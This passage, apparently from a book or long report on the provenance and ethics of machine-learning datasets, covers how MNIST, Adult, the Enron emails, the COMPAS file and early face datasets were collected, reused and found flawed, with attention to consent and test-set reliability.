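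NIST labelled the students' forms with a recognition program that was right about 90 per cent of the time, and people then corrected its labels. They looked at screens of up to 1,024 images that the program had labelled as the same digit and marked the ones that didn't belong. This was faster, but a person looking at a screen full of fours may accept a badly written nine as another four, so some labels in the test set may be wrong.

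### What the writers were told

Both groups filled in versions of the same form, on which NIST explained that it was collecting the sample to test how well computers recognise hand-printed characters. According to Guyon, Haralick and colleagues (1997), in *Data Sets for OCR and Document Image Understanding Research*, NIST told the employees to write a given sequence in each box without letting the characters touch each other or the sides.

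The writers therefore had some idea of the purpose, but it is less clear how freely they took part. The employees received the request through their employer, but 1,300 never returned the form, so refusing was evidently possible. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the students were "forced to fill out and return the forms in class". This remark comes from a discussion of why the students wrote less neatly, and it may be loosely worded. In the same passage, the researchers also call the task a short class exercise.

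Their account of the collection does not mention how NIST chose the school, whether anyone asked the students' parents, or whether the writers knew that NIST would publish the images. The MNIST makers' own description omits these details too. If NIST recorded them, the most likely place is Garris's *Design and Collection of a Handwriting Sample Image Database* (1992). NIST released the employees' forms in April 1990, before federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, so that rule could not have governed how NIST collected them.

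Other handwriting collections of the period involved less consent. Researchers at Buffalo photographed addresses on envelopes passing through a post office, and another group used ZIP codes from undeliverable letters. Guyon and colleagues treat the writers' ignorance as an advantage, since people may write differently when they know that researchers want a sample. NIST similarly used job descriptions that people had written on their 1990 census forms, without knowing that their handwriting would be used this way. In *NIST Special Database 11. NIST Census Miniform Training Database 1*, Janet calls this a "non-sensitive" part of the form.

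Researchers who want natural handwriting therefore have a reason not to ask for permission first. They could ask afterwards, as a bank might with old cheques, but this costs more and some people would refuse.

### A test that did not match the training data

In 1992 NIST and the bureau held a competition. NIST sent 29 organisations the employees' characters for training, then the students' characters, without labels, as the test, and 26 returned results. About half of the programs read more than 95 per cent of the digits correctly. A person who labelled 10,000 of the digits, at about two per second, got 1.57 per cent wrong, and the best program got 1.56 per cent wrong.

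Many entrants complained that the test characters were harder than the training ones. Grother measured the difference for digits in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* (1993) by training the same program on digits from 450 writers in one group and testing it on digits from other writers in each group.

| Trained on | Errors on employees' digits | Errors on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
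| Employees | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A program trained on the employees' digits made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on the employees'. Training on the students' digits gave similar results for both groups, probably because the students' writing varied more and included many of the shapes the employees used. For example, students more often wrote a seven with a bar through it. Kodak, one of the entrants, cut its error rate from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent just by adding crossed sevens to its training data.

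Part of the difference came from who had agreed to write. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that employees who returned the form were more motivated than those who did not, and probably more than the students, who had no choice. They thought the students' attitude was closer to that of the public filling in a census form. The employees, who were freer to refuse, therefore produced the less realistic sample. NIST also used different programs to extract the characters from the two sets of forms. The program used on the employees' forms failed more often, perhaps on the messiest characters, which would have made the employees' digits look neater than they were.

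### How LeCun, Cortes and Burges made MNIST

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, which had entered the competition, and Burges had served on its organising committee. They wanted to compare learning methods, and NIST's split made that difficult because a method could do badly merely by having learned from the neater group. LeCun and Cortes, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, argue that the conclusions of such experiments should not depend on which samples a researcher uses for training and which for testing. The three therefore mixed the groups. The M in MNIST stands for "modified", and the dataset was ready by the summer of 1994. They made it in five steps:

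1. They put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set.
2. They added employees' digits until each set had 60,000, and kept every writer in only one set.
3. They shrank each black-and-white image to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. If a digit is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, it becomes 10 by 20, so each new pixel covers a block of 16 old ones. A block with ink in 12 of its 16 pixels becomes a grey of about three-quarters strength.
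4. They placed the result in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit's centre of mass, the average position of its ink, at the middle of the frame. Cortes had first centred the digits by their outer edges.
5. They kept only 10,000 of the test digits, half from each group, for general use.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, guess that the test set was cut from 60,000 images to 10,000 because the full set was annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 images were never released and later disappeared.

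Mixing the groups made comparisons fairer, but it removed the difficulty of reading digits written by people unlike those a program learned from, which the Census Bureau would have faced in practice. An MNIST score measures how well a program reads digits written by new people from the same two groups.

### Recovering the lost digits

NIST still had the original images and a number for each writer, but the record of which original became which MNIST image had been lost, along with the exact processing steps. Léon Bottou had joined the project in 1994, and MNIST's makers answered his questions, but the details were still missing. He and Chhavi Yadav therefore set out to rebuild the dataset.

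Yadav and Bottou wrote a program that followed the published description of how MNIST was made and ran it on NIST's original images. Programs trained on the result behaved much like those trained on MNIST, but Yadav and Bottou could not reliably match individual digits between the two sets, because many people write nearly identical ones. The best clue was the pattern of grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. They noticed that the faintest zero in their version matched the faintest zero in MNIST, and adjusted the processing until the grey pixels matched.

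To match the rest, they measured the distance between two images, a and b:

d(a, b) = √Σᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i, from 0 to 255, and Yadav and Bottou allowed for small shifts in position. They used a standard algorithm to pair each MNIST image with a different rebuilt one, then examined the worst pairs, corrected their program and tried again. In the final version, QMNIST, the median distance between paired training images is 8.7, whereas changing a single pixel from black to white would give a distance of 255. Only 147 of the 60,000 training images were one pixel out of place. They tuned their program on the training images alone, so the close match on the test images is good evidence that it works.

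The matches revealed several mistakes in MNIST's documentation. Wagstaff's count of the training writers, based on this work, revealed another.

| Subject | Published description | What the matching showed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits by students | 58,527 | 58,646 |
| Writers in the training set | About 250 | 539 |
| First half of the test set | Employees, the easier half | Students, the harder half |
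| Centring | Centre of mass in the middle of the frame | Half a pixel off on average |
| Source of the students' digits | NIST's Special Database 1 | NIST's Test Data 1 |

The last mistake could have sent a reader to the wrong people, since Special Database 1 holds the forms of the Census employees.

The employees' half of the test set also turned out to come from only 48 people, because the makers had taken consecutive images from NIST's file, where each employee's digits were grouped together. In the training set, students' and employees' digits alternate, and the employees' digits are still in their original order. Training programs usually process images in small batches, so about half of a batch may come from one person unless the user shuffles the images first.

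A rounding error left MNIST's digits slightly off-centre. A program trained on properly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set, because the digits there are still off-centre.

### Scores on the recovered digits

By 2019 researchers had published hundreds of results on the same 10,000 test digits. Many worried that people had picked methods that happened to suit those digits, which would make the published scores too high. The 50,000 recovered digits offered a way to check, because nobody had used them in the meantime.

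Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5, a neural network LeCun's group developed in the 1990s, and tested it on both sets. It misread 0.82 per cent of the standard digits and 1.08 per cent of the 50,000 recovered ones. The other methods they tried also did worse on the recovered digits.

| Method | Standard 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
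| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Yadav and Bottou attribute the gap to repeated use of the test set, which they consider a real problem but much smaller than people had feared. Part of the gap may have another cause, because the nearest-neighbour method has hardly any settings to tune, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, almost as much as LeNet-5's. The standard test set was also not a random sample of the original 60,000 digits, since the employees' half came from 48 consecutive writers. If those writers were neater than the other employees, the recovered digits would be harder even for a method that nobody had tuned. There are also so few errors on the standard set that chance could explain part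 of the gap for any single method.

### Why rankings outlast scores

The order of the methods barely changed. In the table, only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, and they were four errors apart on the standard test. Yadav and Bottou explain the stable order with a *paired comparison*, which compares two programs on the same digits.

In their example, program A misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and program B misreads 170. The usual margin of error for an error rate p on n digits is

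± 2√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives A a range of about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent and B a range of about 1.4 to 2.0 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the two scores alone do not clearly show that B is better.

Now look at which digits each program got wrong. Both misread the same 160. A also misread 40 that B read correctly, and B misread 10 that A read correctly. The other 9,950 digits do not help to separate the programs, because both were right or both were wrong. If the programs were equally good, the 50 disagreements should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With 95 per cent confidence, A is worse if

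n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7√(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

where n₁₂ is the number of digits that only A misread and n₂₁ the number that only B misread. The left side is 40 − 10 = 30 and the right side is about 12, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

The same test applies to the two best scores in LeCun's 1999 table, which were only ten errors apart. That gap would be convincing if the two methods disagreed on about 35 digits or fewer, but not if they disagreed on 100.

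Repeated use of a test set weakens conclusions about a program's error rate much faster than conclusions about which of two programs is better. If researchers make many comparisons, some differences will look convincing by chance. A standard remedy is to divide the permitted 5 per cent risk of a mistake by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the finding that B beats A holds for up to 4,545 comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the range for A's error rate widens to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, which includes B's score. An unusually easy set of digits lowers both programs' error rates, so it distorts those rates more than the difference between them.

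The figure of 4,545 is somewhat optimistic. It is based on the assumption that researchers fix their comparisons in advance, but in practice they design new methods after seeing earlier results. The formula also treats every digit as independent evidence. If 20 of A's 40 extra errors were one employee's odd-looking fours, they would be weak evidence of how A reads other people's writing. The employees' digits cause few of the errors on the standard test, so this probably matters little there, but nobody could check until someone had matched the digits to their writers again.

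A stable ranking also does not mean that a program will work on other kinds of data. LeNet-5's error rate rose by about a third on the recovered digits, while in Grother's experiment the error rate quadrupled when a program trained on employees' writing was tested on students' writing. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is much more dangerous than overusing a test set.

### Multi-digit numbers from one writer

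People usually write digits as part of longer numbers, such as a ZIP code or the amount on a cheque. Researchers could always string MNIST digits together, but the digits would usually come from different people. In work first posted in December 2025, Wagstaff used the recovered writer numbers to avoid this. For each test item, she picked a valid ZIP code and a writer at random, then chose that person's images of the five digits. She made 10,000 ZIP codes this way, along with 10,000 cheque amounts and 10,000 times of day.

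Wagstaff's best network misread 0.83 per cent of single MNIST digits. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every digit, it would misread about 4.1 per cent of five-digit codes (1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵ ≈ 0.041), but it misread 2.99 per cent. She suggests that ZIP codes contain a different mix of digits, with fewer eights and nines. The writers probably matter too. MNIST had already used all 500 students, so the 2,505 extra writers she divided between training and testing were all employees, who write more neatly. If she split them about evenly, students make up only about 14 per cent of her test writers, whereas they wrote half of the digits in MNIST's test set.

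Testing on longer numbers also reveals which mistakes matter. The network that misread the fewest cheque amounts did not have the smallest total error in dollars, because one wrong digit in the thousands adds more to the total than many wrong cents. One program misread 13 per cent of ZIP codes beginning with 00, which include Puerto Rico's. The handwriting did not come from Puerto Rico, so the difference must come from the digits in those codes and which writers happened to be chosen.

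Wagstaff notes that the numbers are still artificial, because each person wrote the digits separately, and that employees and Maryland students from around 1990 may not represent the wider population. But the test is harder than plain MNIST, on which the best published accuracy in 2021 was 99.87 per cent, or 13 errors.

### What the missing records cost

Losing track of who wrote which digit did not harm the writers and, if anything, gave them a little extra privacy. NIST (1995) published its whole handwriting collection, including scans of the full forms, and still offers it for download. Anyone can now use Yadav and Bottou's matches to trace an MNIST digit to the page it came from. NIST masked the name on forms where the writer had given one, but the form also asked for the writer's city, and an acquaintance might recognise the handwriting. Identifying a writer this way would reveal very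 little, since the writers only copied out characters and a famous text.

The harm to research was greater. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points on 10,000 digits, but it would have been about 0.08 on 60,000. Researchers argued for years about whether repeated use had made MNIST scores unreliable, without the missing digits that could have helped to settle the question. They also couldn't measure how errors varied from writer to writer, so they didn't know how much a score depended on the handwriting of 48 employees. The documentation wrongly described the first 5,000 test digits as the easy half, which misled anyone who relied on it to choose easier digits.

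Yadav and Bottou could repair much of this because NIST had kept its originals, Bottou knew the old software, and the pixels still carried traces of the processing. But MNIST has more mid-grey pixels and fewer fully dark ones than they could explain. The images also don't show what the students in Maryland were told before they wrote the digits. Only paperwork from the time, or the memories of people who were in the classroom, could show whether the students were free to refuse.

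## Personal records released by public authorities

Adult, the dataset that researchers use most to test whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly, contains answers that members of the public gave to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. Public authorities also released the material for two other popular datasets: the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and the COMPAS file on criminal defendants in Florida. All three releases had a legal basis, but only the survey asked people for consent before collecting their information.

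### Adult and the 1994 survey

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who worked on data mining at the computer maker Silicon Graphics, extracted the Adult dataset from census data and gave it to the UCI repository in 1996. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person by 14 attributes, such as age, sex, race, education and occupation. The task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Kohavi and Becker kept only people who were over 16, had an income above $100, worked at least an hour a week and had a survey weight above 1. The weight is roughly the number of people the row represents.

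Adult's documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several of the bureau's products. Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced it in *Retiring Adult* (2021) to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government uses to estimate unemployment. They searched more than 400 variables in the survey's 1994 income supplement, and accepted one only if every row of Adult still had an exact match. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns, counting income. Country of birth matched once they treated Russia and Guyana as unknown, but they never found the source of the weights column. Their rebuilt table has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult, probably because they could not apply Adult's filter on weights.

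The survey is voluntary, and interviewers ask for consent at the start. Ding and colleagues know of no way for respondents to revoke it. Fabris and colleagues describe the answers as self-reported by consenting respondents, but one adult usually answers for the whole household, so many rows describe people whom no interviewer asked for consent. The bureau removed names before publication and capped the largest capital gains at $99,999, which makes very rich respondents harder to identify.

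### What the $50,000 threshold hid

The $50,000 threshold in Adult was high, since the median income in 1994 was $26,000. About 76 per cent of people in the dataset earned less than $50,000, as did 88 per cent of Black people and 89 per cent of women. A program that answered "no" for everyone would therefore be right about 88 per cent of Black people without having learned anything. Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression, a standard method, was right about 85 per cent of all the people in Adult, 91.4 per cent of the Black people and 92.7 per cent of the women. Its accuracy was higher for Black people and women, but it improved on the constant "no" by only three or four points for them, compared with nine points overall.

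The rebuilt table gives actual incomes, so the team could move the threshold anywhere from $6,000 to $70,000. They used two common definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity requires the program to predict a high income for the same share of each group.
- Equal opportunity requires it to find the same share of the people in each group who really have a high income.

They then tried to make a program fairer by altering the data before training, constraining the training, or adjusting each group's cutoff afterwards. Meeting either definition of fairness reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000. More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by then, so their readers could easily have concluded that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

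*Retiring Adult* offered replacements for the Adult dataset, drawn from a much larger census product, the American Community Survey. The new income task covers 1,664,500 people. A program that satisfied demographic parity in one state often violated it in another. Newer data did not close the gap between white and Black people. In the rebuilt 1994 data, a program correctly identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black ones, and in 2018 data it identified 66.5 and 51.7 per cent. But $50,000 in 2018 bought only about what $30,000 had bought in 1994, so the two tests are not quite the same.

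Folktables, the proposed replacement for UCI Adult, involves less consent because federal law requires people to answer the American Community Survey, while the survey behind UCI Adult was voluntary. Requiring people to take part also makes the sample more representative, as it probably did for the students' handwriting in MNIST.

### How the Enron emails became public

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after its accounting fraud came to light. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gathered Enron's emails as evidence while investigating whether companies had manipulated energy prices in the western United States. On 26 March 2003 the agency posted more than 1.6 million of them online. They came from the mailboxes of more than 150 people, mostly senior managers, and dated from 2000 to 2002.

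In its order, FERC (2003) noted that six freedom-of-information requests were pending and that none was as broad as the release it planned. The agency had a duty to hear objections from Enron, which had submitted the documents, but not from the employees who had written the messages.

FERC later recounted that Enron began asking for the removal of personal details, including Social Security numbers, two days after the release, and that worried employees called the agency's hotline. On 4 April the company asked a federal appeals court to order the removal of all the emails from the site. Three days later the agency took them down temporarily. According to FERC (2004), it also set up an email address where anyone whose details appeared, including current and former employees, could ask for permanent removal.

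Staff then reviewed the documents that people had objected to. In the first batch, FERC cleared 12,057 for release and permanently removed 5,128 containing material such as Social Security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam. In the second, it cleared 52,828 and removed 15,806. About a quarter of the disputed documents stayed off the site. Documents that nobody had objected to went back online. People could object only if they knew they were in the emails, which was hardest for outsiders such as job applicants to find out.

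### From evidence to research data

FERC had published the emails in a format that researchers could not use. Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000 (MIT Technology Review, *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails*, 2013). Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International were building an automated office assistant for DARPA and wanted real email to test it on. Melinda Gervasio and others at SRI repaired the files, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon put them online. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users. Computer scientists have since used the emails to test programs that sort, summarise and prioritise email. Cohen compared the emails to yeast, which biologists study because they understand it well.

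The repaired files still contained private information. The MIT Technology Review article mentions flirtations that revealed at least one extramarital affair. In the sent folder of Vincent Kaminski, a research director who had repeatedly warned about Enron's practices, the reporter found a home phone number, his wife's name and his low opinion of a former colleague. Kaminski said the publication of his messages about personnel complaints and job candidates disturbed him most. One candidate he had interviewed was also upset.

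Carnegie Mellon has removed more messages from its copy over the years because Enron employees asked it to. In *Enron Email Dataset*, Cohen (2015) asks anyone who has the 2004, 2009 or 2011 version to replace it with the May 2015 version, and reminds users that many of the people in the data had no part in the conduct under investigation. He can't make anyone delete an old copy, and other organisations keep their own. The Library of Congress downloaded its copy, *Enron email dataset* (2015), in 2019. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* lists two other versions that their distributor withdrew because they still contained personal information.

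Developers also train language models on the emails. Google engineers used them for a prototype of Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature, but not for the final version (Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives*). The Pile, a large text collection that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 for training language models, includes them because its other sources contain little email. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a privacy study on how to measure what a trained model reveals about its training data, uses 465,611 of the emails for training. Its researchers chose the 2015 version out of respect for the removals.

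They also describe the text as in the public domain because FERC released it. This is doubtful if it means that nobody holds the copyright. Work by federal employees has no copyright in the United States, but Enron's staff were not federal employees, and a private letter's writer does not lose their rights in it when an agency publishes it.

### The COMPAS file

COMPAS is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, court staff usually complete its questionnaire of more than 130 items with the defendant on the day the defendant is jailed or the day after. The tool then gives a score from 1 to 10, and scores of 5 or higher count as medium or high risk.

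ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated whether COMPAS scores, which estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, were biased against Black people. Through a public-records request, it obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records on the county clerk's website, and added jail and prison records. In 2016 they published their findings and posted the data so that others could check the work. The data include obvious identifiers, so Fabris and colleagues call it trivial to re-identify the defendants. In their survey of fairness articles, 81 used COMPAS, more than any other dataset except Adult.

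ProPublica reported that, among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that such a score indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be right. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of its flagged members who reoffend, and m the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

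f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

In ProPublica's file, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Even if, in both groups, 61 per cent of the defendants flagged as high risk reoffended and the score missed 37 per cent of reoffenders, it would wrongly flag 42 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and 26 per cent of white ones. This conflict between definitions of fairness drew many computer scientists to the subject, and they could easily download the file.

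### The error in the two-year data

ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if the police booked them for a new offence within two years of the COMPAS assessment. Its records ended around 1 April 2016, so they covered a full two years only for people assessed by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters applied this cutoff to only some people. They kept everyone who reoffended within two years, whenever they were assessed, but kept others only if they could observe them for two years outside jail and prison.

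People the sheriff's office assessed after the cutoff stayed in the file only if they were arrested again. For example, a man assessed in September 2014 would stay in the file if he was arrested again in January 2015, but would be dropped if he was not arrested again, because the records covered only 19 months after his assessment. As a result, all 998 people in the file assessed after the cutoff were reoffenders. Barenstein removed them and recalculated the figures.

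| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Share who reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Of people with medium or high scores, share who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Of people with low scores, share who did not | 69% | 76% |
| Of non-reoffenders, share with medium or high scores | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Of reoffenders, share with low scores | 37.4% | 37.3% |

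Everyone Barenstein removed had reoffended, so the figure for non-reoffenders could not change. ProPublica's main comparison still holds: 44.8 per cent of Black non-reoffenders were wrongly flagged, compared with 23.5 per cent of white ones. The error matters more to people who train programs on the file, because those programs will overstate the average risk by about nine percentage points. Northpointe used the same data in its rebuttal and also missed the mistake. Many researchers had used the file in the three years since publication, but Barenstein knew of nobody who had pointed out the error.

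### Why critics reject it as a general test

Even with corrected dates, the file records arrests rather than offences, as Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) stress in *It's COMPASlicated*. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 30 of 100 released defendants commit another crime. If the police arrest 20 of the 30 in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 10 in the other, the data will show reoffending rates of 20 and 10 per cent. A program that matched those data perfectly would rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both reoffended at the same rate. Past arrests, which programs use to make the prediction, are skewed in the same way.

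Bao and colleagues also point out that a fairer score need not lead to fairer treatment, because judges can ignore it. Some papers they reviewed treated a high-risk label as the desirable outcome because the file codes it as "positive". They advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a generic example when testing a new fairness method, and recommend well-designed simulations instead. But researchers can invent simulated data that suit their method, and Fabris and colleagues note that using a familiar real dataset is at least a sign that nobody did this.

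Habit also keeps the file in use. Reviewers expect comparisons with earlier work, and researchers sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they use whatever free dataset includes race. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness definitions, accepts the objections but still reports COMPAS results because the method it improves on had used the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the file as its main case study.

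### Is lawful publicity enough?

| | Adult | Enron emails | COMPAS file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground of release | Publication of survey answers for statistics and research | Evidence in a regulator's investigation | Journalists' request for public records |
| What people had agreed to | An interview, often on behalf of a whole household | Nothing; they were writing to colleagues and friends | Nothing beyond answering questions after an arrest |
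| Who chose to publish | The Census Bureau | FERC | The sheriff's office gave the scores to ProPublica, which posted them |
| Names | Removed | Included | Included |

Many researchers think it is enough that such releases are lawful. The Common Rule exempts research on publicly available information, and the same argument would cover police photographs in face datasets. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) uses Enron emails to test search programs that must keep sensitive messages out of their results. It argues that the emails are appropriate to use because they are free to obtain and under no restrictive licence. Paullada and colleagues quote a data scientist who put the attitude more bluntly: "if it is available to us, we ingest it".

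There are reasons beyond convenience to allow reuse of these records without consent. An authority with the legal power to weigh privacy against openness has already done so, and one more copy of a public file does little further harm. If reuse required consent, Enron's executives could have prevented anyone from studying their conduct. Without the public Enron emails, only people with access to a company's servers could study business email.

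But an authority can weigh the interests badly, as FERC showed when it permanently removed more than 20,000 documents it had already published. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) identifies the lack of informed consent as the main ethical concern about the Enron emails. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle office email, uses invented messages but keeps real Enron names and relationships. Its documentation acknowledges that public availability "alone does not establish permission" to reuse every item.

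The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the reply its best-known form in 2004, with a theory called *contextual integrity*. On this view, people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they gave it, rather than treating it as simply secret or public. A patient expects her doctor to pass her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient and type, and by the terms on which it is shared. A change in any of these may break the norms of the setting even if no law forbids it. One of her examples was the move of public records from courthouse files, which a person had to visit, to websites that anyone can search.

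Of these datasets, Adult is used in the way closest to the original purpose of its data, because the respondents gave their answers to an agency whose job is to publish statistics. An Enron employee could expect her employer, or even a court, to read her work email, but was unlikely to expect strangers to train software on it. Defendants in Broward County answered questions so that a court could decide what to do with them.

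In Nissenbaum's theory, a breach of the norms counts against a new flow of information but doesn't settle the matter, because the new flow may serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. The theory therefore doesn't automatically protect wrongdoers who expected secrecy, as Enron's executives did. It also gives ProPublica a strong case, since courts keep public records partly so that citizens can check how they treat people, and its reporters used the Broward County file to do this. A researcher who uses the same file to show that a new algorithm beats an old one usually reveals nothing about the county's courts and doesn't need the defendants' names.

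## Face datasets, from photo sessions to web scraping

Makers of the first face datasets photographed volunteers and usually asked for their consent. From 2007, researchers increasingly copied photographs from the web without asking anyone. Raji and Fried (2021) traced this change in *About Face* through 133 datasets created between 1976 and 2019, which together hold about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. One test collection at NIST accounts for 14.4 million of the people, and one set of celebrity pictures accounts for 50 million of the images.

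Raji and Fried divide the history into four periods.

| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Usual sources | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | Posed photographs | Papers often record it |
| 1996 to 2006 | 37 | 11,250 | Posed photographs, government files | Papers often record it for volunteers |
| 2007 to 2013 | 33 | 46,308 | News sites, Flickr, YouTube, surveillance cameras | Many makers did not ask |
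| 2014 to 2019 | 45 | 2,620,489 | Web searches, photo-sharing sites | Makers rarely asked |

The numbers are approximate, since the datasets in the four periods add up to 120, not 133. The findings on consent come from what the makers wrote about their datasets, not from interviews with the people pictured.

### Police photographs and posed sessions

Researchers usually date automated face recognition to 1964, when the American mathematician Woodrow Bledsoe began work on it with Charles Bisson and Helen Wolf Chan (Taylor, 2024). An intelligence agency that Bledsoe did not name paid for the work. He wanted a program that could match a separate photograph of a suspect to the same person in a book of police mugshots. The program compared distances on the face, such as the width of the mouth. Bledsoe scored it by dividing the number of guesses it needed by the number of faces in the book, so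 finding the right man on the 20th guess in a book of 2,000 would score 0.01. People under arrest could hardly refuse to be photographed by the police, and they had even less say over whether the photographs were used in research.

Over the next three decades, researchers who wanted pictures of faces had to recruit subjects, hire photographers, control the lighting and mark facial features by hand. One dataset from 1988 has 54 images of four people.

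In the 1990s the US Defense Department and NIST spent $6.5 million on a much larger collection called FERET, short for Face Recognition Technology. Photographers held 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, using the same set-up each time, and produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Other researchers could request copies. Papers have cited FERET 8,126 times, more than any other dataset in the survey.

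The volunteers who posed for FERET were helping to develop face recognition, which interested officials because a camera can capture a face without the person's cooperation.

NIST began testing commercial face-recognition products in 2000. The report on that first test describes the people in the images as "unpaid volunteers who had been briefed" and had agreed to take part. Early datasets spread slowly because their makers often had to send them on disks.

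### Visa photographs and mugshots at NIST

NIST soon moved from volunteers to government files. Its first test had used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. Its 2002 test used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applications. The applicants had supplied the photographs to get visas, so using them to test commercial software was a secondary use. By 2013 the programme had 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

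Another NIST collection, the Multiple Encounter Dataset, consists of FBI mugshots, including some of people who have since died. Photographs of the same person from several arrests are useful because they show the face at different ages. The Common Rule does not cover pictures of the dead, just as it does not cover HeLa cells.

In March 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised these practices in the online magazine *Slate*, drawing on public documents and freedom-of-information requests. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, they found that NIST's tests used pictures of visa applicants, travellers boarding aircraft, people arrested but not yet tried, and sexually exploited children. Black people appeared in 47.5 per cent of the photographs in the Multiple Encounter Dataset but made up 12.6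 per cent of the US population. The researchers argued that NIST was unfit to write the rules for face recognition, and that ethicists and advocates for immigrants and children should write them instead.

NIST's spokeswoman, Jennifer Huergo, replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions. The child-exploitation images had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to know whether the software could help its investigations. She said NIST had followed human-subject review and the applicable regulations for data from other agencies.

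That answers the questions about custody and oversight, but she did not claim that anyone in the pictures had consented. NIST's best defence is that such files let it measure how error rates differ between groups. In December 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and Scientific American reported that many of them were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. NIST could measure this because its visa, border and police files cover millions of people from many countries. The defence is stronger for pictures that stay on a government computer, where companies submit software for testing, than for the mugshots that NIST let others download.

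Outsiders still know little about some of NIST's test images. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the children's charity 5Rights asked the agency to be more open about the photographs it uses to test software that estimates people's ages. One recipient of the request was Patrick Grother, who had compared the handwriting of census employees and students thirty years earlier.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

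Programs developed on posed photographs often failed when the light changed or the person had aged, turned away or put on a scarf, so researchers wanted pictures from ordinary life. In 2007 Gary Huang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Raji and Fried regard as the first face dataset taken from the web. The photographs came from Yahoo News, where captions named the people shown. This gave the researchers varied pictures and most of the labels without photographing anyone.

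The dataset's documentation lists 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Raji and Fried give the number of people as 1,680, but that counts only those with at least two pictures. The other 4,069 appear once.

The usual task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the standard test has 6,000 pairs. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace system got 97.35 per cent right, making 159 errors, while people got about 97.5 per cent. Raji and Fried write in one place that DeepFace beat human performance and in another, correctly, that the system approached it.

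Most people in the news photographs had some public role, but researchers building a later dataset, LFW+, added young faces by searching Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager". Raji and Fried object that nobody asked the parents for permission.

### Why researchers stopped asking

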